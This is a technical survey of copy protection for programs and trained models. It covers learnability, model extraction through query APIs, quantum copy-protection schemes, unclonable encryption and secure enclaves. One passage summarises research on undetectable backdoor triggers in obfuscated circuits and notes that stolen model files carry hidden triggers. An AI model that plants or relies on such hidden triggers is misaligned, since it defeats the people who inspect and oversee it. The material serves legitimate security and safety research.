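The family is learnable with error *δ* if some feasible observer wins with probability at least 1 − *δ*. This is essentially Aaronson's definition, except that he gives the observer a quantum computer and lets *h* be a quantum state. The referee must draw *x* after the observer loses access to the box, because otherwise the observer could run the box on *x*.

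Learnability is defined for families of functions because any single function is trivially learnable by an observer who already has its program. Calling one function learnable means that it comes from a learnable family. Aaronson notes that small families are always learnable. If an observer knows that a vendor uses one of 1,000 pricing rules, the observer can keep choosing inputs on which the remaining rules disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so 999 queries are enough.

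Valiant's own definition, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, is stricter because the learner sees only random examples and must succeed for every member of the family and every distribution of inputs. Random examples correspond to passive observation, such as reading answers that other customers have published. A paying customer can choose which questions to ask, which can make learning far easier.

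Suppose a program takes 1,000 yes-or-no facts about a person as input, but its decision depends on only ten of them. An observer with random examples must work out which ten matter, and there are more than 10²³ ways to pick ten facts from 1,000. Servedio calls the problem notoriously difficult and says that, when the distribution of inputs is arbitrary, no method is known to be much faster than searching through the possibilities.

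A customer who chooses his queries can start with two people who got different decisions. He changes half of the facts on which they differ in one person's record to match the other's, and sees whether the decision changes. If it does, one of the facts he changed matters. Otherwise, one of the remaining differences does. After about ten steps of this, he has found one relevant fact. He repeats the process with the facts he has found fixed at various values until he has all ten, and then tries their 1,024 combinations.

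### Why nobody can copy-protect a learnable function

Aaronson's argument against protecting learnable functions has three premises:

1. Anyone who can run a program can query it.
2. If its function is learnable, these queries are enough to build an ordinary program that computes the function, at least nearly.
3. Anyone can copy an ordinary program.

A customer who can run a program that computes a learnable function can learn the function from the program's outputs and then supply working programs to other people. He never has to look inside the original, so it makes no difference whether the vendor obfuscated it, sealed it in a chip or encoded it in a quantum state.

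Aaronson defines a copy-protection scheme as having security *δ* if the extra programs a pirate produces are wrong, on average, at least a fraction *δ* of the time. He proves that if a family can be learned with error *δ*, no scheme can protect it with security *δ* + 2^(−*n*), where *n* is the number of input bits.

By contrast, he notes, learnable functions are oddly trivial to obfuscate, since the vendor can publish the program that a learner would have built. Someone who reads that program learns nothing they couldn't have learned from the answers.

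This obstacle does not apply to unlearnable functions, although others may. *Unclonable Cryptography with Unbounded Collusions and Impossibility of Hyperefficient Shadow Tomography* (Çakan and Goyal, 2023) shows how to protect all unlearnable functions using an idealised oracle, and cites a proof that some cannot be protected without one. Any such protection works only if the pirate's computing time is limited, because Aaronson proves that a pirate with unlimited computing power can break every quantum scheme.

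Anyone who can run an ordinary program can query it repeatedly. For a quantum program, this needs a proof, because reading an answer out of a quantum state can disturb the state. Aaronson shows that if the program gives the right answer with probability 1 − *ε*, the customer can restore the state after each run to within a distance of √*ε*. With *ε* = 10⁻²⁰, a million queries disturb the state by at most one part in 10,000 in total. Customers can reach this reliability by buying several copies of the state and using them together.

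A vendor could deliberately give up reliability and sell a quantum program that works only once. Aaronson remarks that such a program is copy-protected by definition, because a customer who could copy it could run the copies on different inputs. The vendor would then be selling single answers, much as a server operator does.

Aaronson's proof hardly depends on the premise about copying. Even if the learner could only produce another quantum program, the pirate would still have a usable original and could run the learner again for each new customer.

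### Copies that are almost right

The argument's weakest point is the word "nearly" in its premise about learning. Consider a program that computes a parity of its input unless the first three bits are all zero. For those inputs, an eighth of all inputs, it returns one bit of a pseudorandom function. An imitator can learn the parity and guess the rest, which gives the right answer on 7/8 + 1/16 of random inputs, or 93.75%. No feasible observer does noticeably better. For this program, Aaronson's argument rules out forcing every pirated copy to fail on more than 1/16 of inputs, but a vendor might still be able to make every copy fail on that fraction.

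Whether a program that fails this often is worth anything depends on what it does. A film recommender would still sell, but a program that decrypts a pay-television signal might be useless.

If a learner succeeds on every distribution of inputs, as PAC learning requires, a vendor can't rely on such leftover errors for protection. A technique called boosting runs the learner repeatedly, with more emphasis on the examples its earlier attempts got wrong, and combines the results. Servedio explains that this can make the error as small as one likes, while the resources needed grow only moderately. Boosting can't help the imitator of the mixed program, because he has no method that beats guessing on the inputs that start with three zeros.

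A low error rate also holds only for inputs like those in the learner's test. Servedio compares the learner to an animal that knows which plants are good to eat on the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. If someone imitates an image classifier by sending it photographs of pets, the copy may fail on X-rays even if it agrees with the original on every pet photograph. The imitator can send X-rays too, if he thinks of it and can get some, but no one can cover every kind of input a future user might send.

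### One secret input

In the extreme case, an owner can make a program behave differently on a single secret input. Suppose the program answers normally on everything except a random 128-bit string *s*. An observer who sends a billion billion queries has less than one chance in 10²⁰ of trying *s*. His copy could agree with the original on every other input, and so have almost perfect fidelity, but still lack the special behaviour.

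Whether an observer has stolen a program by copying its behavior on every input except a secret one, *s*, depends on what the program is for. If *s* only unlocks a hidden greeting, the copy is as good as the original. But if the program checks passwords, answering "yes" to *s* and "no" to everything else, a copy that always answers "no" is worthless, even though it is wrong on only one of 2¹²⁸ inputs. Aaronson calls such programs point functions and treats them as candidates for quantum copy protection. Whether they count as learnable depends on how the referee in the game chooses test inputs. If the referee draws them uniformly, an observer can win almost every time by always answering "no", but if the referee tests *s* half the time, the observer wins only about half the time.

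Halving makes at most one mistake on this family of 2¹²⁸ programs. It predicts "no" until somebody enters the password, and that one mistake reveals the password. An observer can therefore make few mistakes without learning the secret.

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, studies a game in which the defender has the program's full text. An attacker starts with a function *f*, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces a version that differs from *f* on the trigger and on at most a tiny share of other inputs. The defender gets either the original with a random input or the altered version with the trigger, and has to say which.

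If the family is efficiently PAC learnable, the defender can detect the trigger by training new programs on small random samples of the answers and taking a majority vote of their outputs on the suspicious input. Small samples are unlikely to contain an altered answer, so the new programs behave like the original, unaltered program. If their vote differs from the answer of the program being checked, the input is the trigger.

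Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence against hidden triggers exists for Boolean circuits of feasible size in general, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and functions that are hard to reverse exist. Their attacker obfuscates a pseudorandom function and flips its answer on the trigger. Even a defender who holds both the code and the trigger can do hardly better than guess whether the answer was flipped. So a thief who copies a model's file also copies any hidden trigger, and may be unable to find it. An imitator who trains on the model's answers will most likely not reproduce the trigger.

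### Programs that keep learning

So far we have assumed that the hidden function doesn't change. Suppose the owner updates a model every week, and each update changes the answers to 1% of inputs, picked anew each time. If changed answers never change back, a copy that was perfect in January will agree with the current version on about 59% of inputs a year later. The thief's copy still works as well as the January model did, but it no longer matches the product the owner is selling.

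An observer can keep up with changes to the key of a learnable function. If the owner of a 128-bit parity function changes the key 52 times over a million answers, the observer can treat each possible history, meaning the 53 keys and the times of the changes, as one candidate. Writing down a history takes 6,784 bits for the keys and about 811 for the times, so halving would make at most about 7,600 mistakes in a million predictions.

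The owner could prevent an observer from working out the key by changing it after every 100 answers, since 100 equations cannot determine 128 unknown bits. But few customers would pay for a program whose answers change that often for no apparent reason.

The source of the updates matters. Li and Teng describe how a trained language model can adapt to a new task using the text it is given, while its weights stay fixed. That ability is part of the function, which takes the whole conversation as input, so a thief who copies the file gets it too. If the owner retrains the model on public data by a known method, the thief can do the same.

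A copy becomes outdated only if the updates rely on something the thief lacks, such as private corrections from customers or the money to retrain. A vendor who ships programs can therefore send updates only to registered buyers, which protects later versions but not the current one.

### Learned from data, but learnable from queries?

Training finds a neural network's weights from examples in feasible time, but this does not necessarily mean that every trained model is learnable from examples by someone else. An imitator could collect inputs, let the model label them and run his own training procedure, but he might not find a similar function.

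An outsider may not be able to learn a program from its predictions even if the developer trained it on data, because the developer may have had examples that queries would not reveal. Suppose a company trains a support program on records that include 10,000 random 128-bit access codes, so that the program recognises each of them. The program learns the codes easily from the records, but an outsider who can only send queries has almost no chance of finding one, because there are too many possible codes to try.

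Trained models differ from this example in degree. Their developers had large collections of realistic inputs, and an imitator without one may not know which inputs to try. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that the reported successes of imitation attacks are mostly due to data the attackers already had. An attacker with plenty of good examples could have trained a decent model without querying the target. The paper calls for tests in which the attacker starts with little or no data, so that success would depend on the queries.

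In other respects an imitator is better off than the developer was. People had labelled some of the developer's training examples wrongly, but the imitator wants to reproduce the model's own answers, so every answer is a correct label for his purpose. He can also choose his inputs. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) treats model theft as learning with chosen queries, and points out that prediction services reveal richer information than earlier learning theory had assumed.

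Successful training is good evidence that somebody with similar data and a similar budget could reach similar accuracy on ordinary inputs. It is much weaker evidence that their model would give the same answers as the original. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* reports that even retraining with the original's own data and settings left some disagreement. An imitator who wants to remove that disagreement has to get the information from the original model's answers.

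## Quantum programs that cannot be copied

A thief who can't learn a function from its outputs has to copy the program, which quantum copy protection is meant to prevent. The vendor encodes the program in a quantum state that a customer can run as often as he likes but can't turn into two working programs. Aaronson proposed this in 2009. Other researchers have since shown that it is possible for some kinds of program, under strong assumptions, and impossible for others.

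### The piracy game

Cryptographers define copy protection through a game. Behera, Cakan and Goyal (2026), in *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. The vendor picks a function *f* from a known family, encodes it as a quantum program and gives the program to a pirate.
2. The pirate performs any quantum computation he can afford and produces two quantum systems. He gives one to each of two accomplices, whom the literature calls freeloaders.
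3. The freeloaders can no longer communicate. Each receives an input and tries to compute *f* on it.
4. The pirate wins if both answers are right.

A pirate can always give the whole program to one freeloader and let the other guess. If the answers are yes or no, this strategy wins half the time. A scheme is secure if no feasible pirate can do noticeably better.

The game forbids the freeloaders to communicate because one without a program could otherwise ask the one who has it. Nothing enforces this rule outside the game. A buyer of one protected program can put it online and sell its answers to thousands of people. The buyer can also resell the program, but then loses it. Copy protection limits how many machines can run the program independently, but not how many people benefit from each one.

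### What counts as a working copy

*New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (Aaronson, Liu and colleagues, 2020) shows that defining a good pirated program as one that is right on at least a certain share of random inputs fails when the pirate's two programs are entangled. Separate descriptions of two entangled programs do not capture their joint state.

Write |*P*⟩ for the genuine program and |*D*⟩ for a dummy that outputs junk. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of several states, and the square of each weight is the probability that a measurement finds that state. The pirate can prepare

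(|*P*⟩|*D*⟩|0⟩ + |*D*⟩|*P*⟩|1⟩)/√2

The first position holds one freeloader's program, the second holds the other's, and the last bit records who has the real one. Each freeloader's program is right half the time. If "good" means right on half of all inputs, the pirate has made two good programs, even though there is still only one working program and he has only hidden who holds it. Any pirate can do this, so no scheme could meet the definition.

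A higher threshold creates the opposite problem. Suppose the pirate prepares

√(1/3) |*P*⟩|*P*⟩ + √(2/3) |*D*⟩|*D*⟩

Each program is now right only a third of the time, so it fails any threshold above that. But with probability 1/3 both freeloaders hold a perfect program, so a vendor would not consider the scheme secure. Aaronson's original definition, which uses the expected number of right answers, also misses this attack, because the two programs together give 2/3 of a right answer on average, less than one honest program does.

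Aaronson and colleagues solve both problems by turning "works on a share *γ* of inputs" into a measurement, an idea from Mark Zhandry. One way to test a program is to draw a random input, run the program on it and check the answer. A matrix *M* describes this test, and a program in state *σ* passes with probability Tr[*Mσ*]. Each eigenvector of *M* is a program with a definite success rate, equal to its eigenvalue, so a program with eigenvalue 0.9 is right on 90% of inputs. The referee measures the eigenvalue and accepts the program if the result is at least *γ*. The measurement leaves the program in a state with that success rate, so a program accepted once will be accepted again.

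In the pirate's first superposition, the referee always measures 1 for one program and 0 for the other, so the pirate never wins. In the second, the referee measures 1 for both programs a third of the time, so the pirate wins that often. The exact measurement may take too long, but Zhandry found an approximation whose running time grows only polynomially as the referee demands more precision.

The referee also needs a rule for what counts as a right answer. Many signature schemes allow several valid signatures for the same message, so a pirate might split a signing program into two programs that produce valid signatures but never the one the original would have produced. A referee that only compared outputs with the original's would miss this piracy. Aaronson and colleagues therefore let the referee accept any output that has a chosen relation to the input, such as being a valid signature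 for that message.

Supplying several copies of a program's state makes the program more reliable, but it also gives customers another way to share it. A customer who tolerates a few more errors can give half the copies to a friend, which Aaronson compares to donating a kidney.

### A token that can sign only once

Aaronson and colleagues build their protected programs from a signing token, a quantum state invented by Shalev Ben-David and Or Sattath. Its holder can validly sign the bit 0 or the bit 1, but not both.

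To make a token, the vendor secretly picks a set *A* of *n*-bit strings. *A* is a random subspace with half the full dimension, so it contains 2^(*n*/2) strings, and adding any two of them bit by bit modulo 2 gives another. A second set, *A*^⊥, contains every string whose product with each string in *A* is even, where the product counts the positions in which both strings have a 1. Nonzero strings in *A* are signatures on 0, and nonzero strings in *A*^⊥ are signatures on 1. The token is the equal superposition of all strings in *A*:

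|*A*⟩ = (1/√|*A*|) Σ |*v*⟩, summed over all *v* in *A*

A standard quantum operation, the Hadamard transform, turns |*A*⟩ into |*A*^⊥⟩, and applying it again restores the original state. For example, let *A* be the set of two-bit strings {00, 01}, so *A*^⊥ is {00, 10}. The token is (|00⟩ + |01⟩)/√2. Measuring it can give 01, a signature on 0. Applying the transform first gives (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, and measuring that can give 10, a signature on 1.

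The first measurement destroys the superposition. If the holder of a 256-bit token measures it to get a signature on 0 and then applies the transform, he gets a uniformly random string, which is a signature on 1 with probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸. Ben-David and Sattath proved that any method of getting both signatures with probability *ε* needs on the order of √*ε* · 2^(*n*/4) queries, even with an oracle that reports whether any string belongs to *A* or *A*^⊥. For *n* = 256 and a 1% chance of success, that is about two billion billion queries, ignoring a constant factor.

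To protect *f*, the vendor also picks a random function *H* and supplies two oracles:

- *O*₁(*x*, signature) returns *H*(*x*) if the signature is valid for 0.
- *O*₂(*x*, signature) returns *f*(*x*) XOR *H*(*x*) if the signature is valid for 1.

Both oracles return no answer otherwise. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 where they differ, so applying it twice with the same string restores the original. If *f*(*x*) is 1011 and *H*(*x*) is 0110, then *O*₂ returns 1101, and 1101 XOR 0110 gives back 1011. Either oracle's answer looks random on its own.

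A customer needs both answers but can produce only one signature, so he queries the oracles without measuring a signature. He sends *O*₁ the whole superposition |*A*⟩ together with *x*. Every valid signature in the superposition gives the same answer *H*(*x*), so reading the answer doesn't show which signature the oracle used, and the superposition survives. He then applies the Hadamard transform to the token, sends the resulting state |*A*^⊥⟩ to *O*₂, reads the second answer and transforms the token back.

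The all-zeros string disturbs the token slightly, because it belongs to both sets but isn't a valid signature. For *n* = 256, the oracle rejects with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Each reading changes the token by at most 2⁻⁶⁴, by Aaronson's bound on the damage from reading a nearly certain answer, so a customer can use the token billions of times.

### From two working programs to two signatures

Aaronson and colleagues show that a pirate who could turn one such program into two could also either learn *f* from its answers or produce both signatures.

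If the pirate's first program hardly ever queried *O*₂, it would work almost as well with *O*₂ replaced by an oracle that always refuses to answer. The only other oracle, *O*₁, returns random strings unrelated to *f*, so anyone can simulate it. The pirate would then have used only queries to make a working program for *f* that needs no further access to *f*, which contradicts the premise that nobody can learn *f*. The same reasoning applies if his second program hardly ever queries *O*₁, because *f*(*x*) XOR *H*(*x*) also looks random to someone who never sees *H*(*x*).

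So the first program must send valid signatures on 1 to *O*₂, and the second must send valid signatures on 0 to *O*₁. The pirate runs the first program on random inputs, interrupts it at a random query to *O*₂ and measures the signature. He does the same with the second program and *O*₁. This gives him a signature on each bit, which the token's security rules out.

Entanglement complicates this step because the pirate might have correlated the programs so that whenever he extracts a signature from one, the attempt on the other fails. Most of the technical work goes into showing that such correlations don't help him.

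### How much the oracles assume

Aaronson's 2009 theorem, the first general result, covers every family of functions that nobody can learn from queries, but it needs a quantum oracle, a box that can perform any operation on quantum states. His program for *f* is a random quantum state, which the oracle prepares from a description of *f*. The oracle then computes *f*(*x*) for anyone who presents the state and *x*.

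The theorem also applies only to pirates who more than double their number of programs. Turning one program into two exactly doubles the number, so the theorem doesn't rule out the attack in the piracy game above.

Aaronson and colleagues removed the need for a quantum oracle. Their *O*₁ and *O*₂ are classical oracles, which compute ordinary functions, although users may send them superpositions. A vendor can try to replace a classical oracle with an obfuscated program that computes the same function. The security proof then no longer applies, but the vendor has a concrete scheme to test, whereas nobody knew even a heuristic replacement for Aaronson's quantum oracle.

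A vendor who sells many programs faces a further risk. If he gave every customer the same token |*A*⟩, a group of them could work out *A* by measuring about *n* copies, a known attack described in *More is Less* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Çakan and Goyal's scheme avoids this by randomising each customer's program afresh. *More is Less* instead studies identical random states of *n* qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) and returns to a quantum oracle. It proves that making one more copy takes about 2^(*n*/2) oracle queries however many copies the pirate already holds, as long as he has far fewer than 2ⁿ, whereas earlier bounds grew weaker as the pirate bought more copies.

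Forging takes a number of queries that grows with the square root of the number of extra copies, so a hundred take about ten times as many queries as one. Hao and colleagues apply the bound to copy protection for functions whose answers one can check without running the original program, such as signing and decryption.

### An unlearnable program that nobody can protect

When programs are real code rather than oracles, being unlearnable isn't enough to protect them from copying. *Secure Software Leasing*, by Ananth and La Placa, constructs programs that nobody can learn from queries but that anyone with a working version, quantum or not, can copy. The argument is related to the self-testing program that Barak and colleagues used against obfuscation.

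It uses two cryptographic tools. Quantum fully homomorphic encryption lets someone run a quantum program on encrypted data and get the encrypted result, without the decryption key. Lockable obfuscation produces a program that releases a stored secret only when its input passes a hidden test. The vendor picks random secret strings *a* and *b* and a pair of encryption keys. The program then behaves as follows:

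- On an input of all zeros, it returns an encryption of *a*, the public key and a locked program.
- On the input *a*, it returns *b*.
- On anything else, it returns zeros.

When the locked program receives an encryption of *b*, it releases the decryption key and the random numbers used to encrypt *a*.

Someone with only query access gets the encryption of *a* but can't read it, so he can't submit *a* and never obtains *b*. A pirate who holds the quantum program can proceed as follows:

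1. He runs it on zeros and receives the encrypted *a*.
2. He runs the quantum program again under encryption, with the encrypted *a* as its input. The result is an encryption of *b*.
3. He gives this to the locked program and receives the decryption key.
4. He decrypts *a* and *b* and writes out the original program as an ordinary file.

The attacker uses the quantum program only twice and can restore its state afterwards. The attack doesn't contradict the oracle theorems, because nobody can run an oracle under encryption. Ananth and La Placa assume that quantum computers can't feasibly solve noisy linear equations, a problem called learning with errors (LWE), and that the homomorphic encryption they need exists.

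Aaronson and colleagues point out that this kind of counterexample can't affect programs that a vendor can watermark, because a pirate who could always recover the original program from a marked one could remove the mark. They conjecture that their scheme, with obfuscated programs in place of the oracles, protects every function that can carry a watermark that can't be removed.

### One bit that two people cannot both read

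Protecting a message is simpler than protecting a program. In unclonable encryption, the sender uses an ordinary secret key to encrypt ordinary data as a quantum state. A pirate intercepts the state and splits it between two accomplices, who then both receive the key. The attack succeeds only if both can read the message. If the message is a single bit, they can succeed half the time by agreeing on a guess, so the question is whether the sender can keep every pirate's chance of success close to one half.

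For years, the proofs needed an idealised random function or another unusual assumption. *Towards Unconditional Uncloneable Encryption* (2026) proposed a scheme in which pirates seem to win with probability at most ½ + 1/(2√*K*), where *K* is the number of keys. The paper proved this bound for 2 to 7 keys and supported it numerically for up to 17, but for large numbers of keys it proved only a bound of 5/8. Bhattacharyya, Broadbent and Culf (2026) went further in *The uncloneable bit exists*. But Ragavan (2026) reports in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* that earlier schemes still had either weak security or encryption that took too long to compute.

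Ragavan's scheme has neither defect. The key assigns each of *n* qubits one of three standard yes-or-no measurements or none at all, with at least one qubit measured. Each measurement gives +1 or −1. The sender prepares a random state whose results multiply to +1 if the bit is 0 and to −1 if it is 1. A recipient with the key measures the qubits and multiplies. Both freeloaders read the bit with probability at most

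½ + ½√(2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1))

With 40 qubits, this exceeds one half by about one in two million. The proof holds even against pirates with unlimited computing power. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth and Sahai, 2026) addresses the same problem.

Longer messages and reusable keys bring back computational assumptions because, as *Unclonable Encryption in the Haar Random Oracle Model* (2026) explains, a reusable unclonable scheme is also a reusable ordinary cipher. *A Note on Boosting Uncloneable Encryption in Microcrypt* (Bartusek and Goldin, 2026) shows that such a cipher, combined with unclonable encryption of a single bit, is enough to encrypt messages of any length unclonably.

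A company could use such a scheme to ship a model's weights. A thief who intercepted the shipment couldn't both pass it on intact and keep anything he could decrypt if the key later leaked. But the protection ends when the recipient decrypts the weights, because they are then an ordinary file that can be copied.

Ragavan's states also can't carry a protected program. Behera and colleagues note that anyone who can test whether such a state is correct can learn and copy it. A customer can do this test by running the program and checking its answers.

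### Best-possible copy protection

*How to Use Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Coladangelo and Gunn, 2024) proposes a single copy-protection method that works whenever any method does, so that a vendor need not design a scheme for each kind of program. The method builds on iO, which hides which of two equivalent circuits the owner started from, and extends it to quantum programs. The paper's obfuscator, qsiO, takes any quantum program for *f* and returns another quantum program for *f*. If two programs compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart.

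Suppose some scheme CP protects *f*. Both qsiO(*f*) and qsiO(CP(*f*)) are made from programs for *f*, so no pirate can tell them apart, and a pirate who can copy one can copy the other. Anyone who holds CP(*f*) can apply qsiO to it, so if qsiO(CP(*f*)) could be copied, CP would not protect *f*. Therefore qsiO(*f*) is at least as hard to copy as CP(*f*), and the vendor doesn't need to know what CP is.

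The "best possible" protection may still be no protection at all, since qsiO can't protect a learnable function or the programs of Ananth and La Placa. Coladangelo and Gunn construct qsiO only with a quantum oracle, and they say it is unclear what could replace the oracle.

Coladangelo and Gunn do identify a large group of programs that qsiO would protect. A program is puncturable if its owner can remove its answer on one chosen input *x*, leaving every other answer intact, so that the remaining program *f*ₓ doesn't reveal the missing answer. In the stricter version, nobody who holds *f*ₓ can feasibly tell *f*(*x*) from the original program's answer on a random input. In the weaker version, nobody who holds *f*ₓ can feasibly compute an acceptable answer for *x*, such as a valid signature. They prove that copying the obfuscated program is about as hard as filling in the missing answer.

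### Programs with provable protection

The simplest candidates are point functions, such as password checkers. Compute-and-compare programs generalise them by computing some function *g* of the input *x* and answering "yes" if *g*(*x*) equals a secret value. One example is a program that accepts any ten-digit code with the right digits in the third, fifth and eighth places.

These programs show that the piracy game needs another rule, for how the referee chooses the freeloaders' inputs. If the inputs were random, programs that always output "no" would pass, as in the learning game. Behera and colleagues use a more natural test, in which both freeloaders receive the secret input half the time and the same random input the other half.

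The same question arises with decryption keys. A television company broadcasts one encrypted signal to all its subscribers, so two pirated decoders would receive the same input. Most earlier proofs used independent inputs. Behera and colleagues show that security against independent inputs doesn't imply security against identical ones, although many researchers had assumed it did. They count seven earlier definitions of security for decryption keys and introduce one that implies them all. Their definition lets the pirate choose between identical and separate challenges, and also allows correlated ones.

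Behera and colleagues base their proof on a game with a modified signing token. The vendor shifts every string in the token's superposition by a secret string *s* and flips some signs according to another secret string *t*. After the pirate has split the state, both freeloaders receive the same random strings *u* from *A* and *v* from *A*^⊥. Each must work out whether the total number of 1s that *u* shares with *t* and *v* shares with *s* is odd or even. One person with the whole state can do this easily. With 256 qubits, the probability that both freeloaders succeed exceeds one half by less than 10⁻³⁸. Behera and colleagues found the proof of this bound with help from ChatGPT-5.6 Sol, and their paper is still a preprint.

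The table lists what researchers can prove about particular kinds of program. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second row is a 2021 result by Coladangelo, Liu, Liu and Zhandry, which Coladangelo and Gunn recount.

| Protected programs | Assumptions | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-and-compare programs, with security below the usual standard | An idealised random function that everyone can query | *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* |
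| Puncturable pseudorandom functions | iO and an especially strong form of LWE | Coladangelo and Gunn |
| Puncturable programs, stricter condition | qsiO and injective one-way functions | Coladangelo and Gunn |
| Puncturable programs, weaker condition | The same, plus unclonable encryption | Coladangelo and Gunn |
| Decryption keys, including identical challenges | iO and one-way functions | Behera and colleagues |
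| Point functions, compute-and-compare programs and all puncturable programs, including identical challenges | iO and LWE | Behera and colleagues |

Unclonable encryption was still an open problem when Coladangelo and Gunn listed it as an assumption, and the 2026 schemes probably supply what they need. The iO assumption is harder to remove because the obfuscator must withstand quantum attackers, and they wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to build such an obfuscator from well-founded assumptions. Existing iO software is also far too slow for real programs, so vendors can't yet turn these theorems into a product.

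### Leases and serial numbers

Some vendors could manage with less than full copy protection. Ananth and La Placa give the example of Microsoft, which may not care if pirated copies of Office exist as long as they won't run on ordinary Windows machines. In secure software leasing, the vendor supplies a quantum state and an official procedure, Run, that uses the state to compute the program's outputs. A pirate succeeds only if the extra copy works with Run.

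A lease can last forever or expire. If it lasts forever, a customer must not be able to produce two copies that both work with Run. If it expires, the customer returns the state and the vendor checks it with a secret key. If the state passes, whatever the customer kept must no longer work with Run. Expiring leases would suit trial versions and subscriptions.

Ananth and La Placa build permanent leases for compute-and-compare programs whose owner can find an accepted input from the code. The lease contains a token |*A*⟩, two obfuscated programs that recognise strings in *A* and *A*^⊥, an obfuscated version of the leased program, and a proof that the parts belong together. The Run algorithm checks the proof and the token before computing an answer. A pirate who keeps the ordinary parts unchanged needs a second token, which he can't make. If he changes them, he needs a new proof, which requires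 knowing an input that the program accepts, and the obfuscation hides such inputs. The security proof assumes quantum-secure obfuscation for subspaces, a strong form of LWE and a random string published by a trusted party.

This lease does little against someone who steals a model for his own use. The part that computes the answers is an ordinary obfuscated program, so a thief can copy it, ignore the token and run it without the official procedure. Full copy protection would prevent this, because it holds even when the freeloaders run their programs in any way they like.

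Ananth and La Placa's unlearnable programs cannot be leased securely either. A pirate can recover the ordinary program from the leased state, restore that state and return it, then use the recovered program to make a new leased state.

Aaronson and colleagues introduce copy detection, which combines a watermark with quantum money. Each quantum banknote has a serial number, and anyone can verify the note but nobody can duplicate it. The vendor embeds a banknote's serial number in the program as a watermark and sells the two together. To check a copy, an inspector verifies the banknote and compares its number with the mark. A pirate who wants two copies to pass needs either a second banknote with the same number, which the security of the money rules out, or a program with a different mark, which the security of the watermark rules out.

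Aaronson and colleagues prove that the scheme works for any suitably watermarkable function if publicly verifiable quantum money exists. But the customer runs an ordinary program, so anyone he gives it to can run it too. The scheme protects buyers who want to know whether their copy is genuine, and vendors who can inspect the copies in use.

### Is a trained model like any of these programs?

Coladangelo and Gunn say that the theory doesn't yet cover complex software such as video games, whose behaviour comes with almost no formal guarantees. They suggest puncturing as a test that a vendor could at least apply informally. An image classifier fails this test if, for example, the owner removes its answer for one photograph of a cat and gives a thief the rest of the program. The thief can brighten one pixel, run the program on the altered photograph and get "cat", which is very likely the missing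 answer.

If one answer is removed from a model that generalises well, it can be inferred from the others, because the model gives similar answers to similar inputs, whereas the answers of a pseudorandom function reveal nothing about one another. The theorems about puncturable programs therefore don't apply to a classifier, and a vendor has little reason to expect the methods used in their proofs to work for one, although this doesn't prove that a classifier can't be protected.

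If a classifier returns probabilities to sixteen decimal places, a thief may be unable to predict the last few digits. The owner could then perhaps protect the program in the strict sense that any second copy gets those digits wrong, but the errors would not matter to anyone using a pirated copy.

The theorem of Aaronson and colleagues offers the owner somewhat more, because it works with a threshold. If imitators could never match a model on more than 95% of inputs, the oracle scheme could prevent a pirate from making two programs that each match it on 99%. The owner would first have to show that imitators can't exceed 95%. Failed attempts to imitate the model would be evidence of this, but not proof.

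Parts of a trained model can resemble functions that can be copy-protected. The support program that memorised access codes handles those codes like a point function with many secret inputs. Behera and colleagues also cover point functions with several secret inputs, so a vendor could in principle move this part into a separate protected program. The vendor could also sell a model with a copy-protected signing key that certifies its answers. A pirate could still imitate the answers but couldn't supply a second key to certify them.

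### Storing and running a quantum program

A protected program lasts only as long as the quantum state that carries it. A stray interaction between a qubit and its surroundings can destroy a superposition much as a measurement does. If each of a token's 256 qubits had a one in a thousand chance of an error every hour, the whole token would have about a 0.2% chance of going a day without an error.

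Error correction can extend this by spreading one logical qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checking them for errors, without measuring the information they hold. This doesn't violate the no-cloning theorem, because the physical qubits share one state and don't each hold a copy. In the surface code, a common design, a logical qubit takes 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits, where a larger *d* protects against more errors. With *d* = 25, a 256-qubit token would need about 320,000 physical qubits, and the customer's machine would have to keep checking them for as long as he owned the program.

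Running the program takes far more. In Aaronson and colleagues' scheme, the customer sends a superposition of signatures to *O*₂, which contains *f*. If the vendor has replaced *O*₂ with an obfuscated program, the customer must run all of it on a quantum computer, because an ordinary chip would measure the signature and ruin the token. For a large language model, that means doing all its arithmetic on error-corrected qubits, and obfuscation adds further overhead.

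Leasing and copy detection need much less quantum hardware because they use quantum states only to verify the copy. An ordinary computer can do the rest. Ragavan's encryption is even simpler because it handles each qubit separately, but a recipient who wants to decrypt later must store the qubits until then.

When Aaronson proposed these ideas, he named storing qubits as the main technical obstacle to quantum money. Quantum key distribution, which uses quantum states to agree on secret keys, became practical earlier because its users only have to transmit qubits. Sending a model's weights as light also avoids long storage.

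## Hardware that runs a model without handing over its weights

Instead of waiting for quantum programs, a vendor can use hardware that lets customers run a model without giving them a readable copy of its weights. Some of these methods work with chips already on sale. In each case, the protection depends on what a thief can do to the physical device.

### Sealed processors

An enclave is a part of a computer whose contents the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read. The customer receives the weights as an encrypted file, and the vendor releases the key only to an enclave:

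1. The processor loads the vendor's software into the enclave and computes a short fingerprint of it.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. Engineers call this signed report an attestation.
3. The vendor's server checks the report and sends the decryption key to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and answers the customer's queries.

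Confidential computing extends this idea from small programs to entire virtual machines and, since Nvidia's H100, to AI chips. The H100 and the main processor encrypt the data they exchange. Inside the chip's package, the weights are unencrypted but protected by access controls, so the chip can compute on them without extra work. Most of the slowdown comes from transfers between the chip and the processor, and a large model that stays loaded between queries needs few of them.

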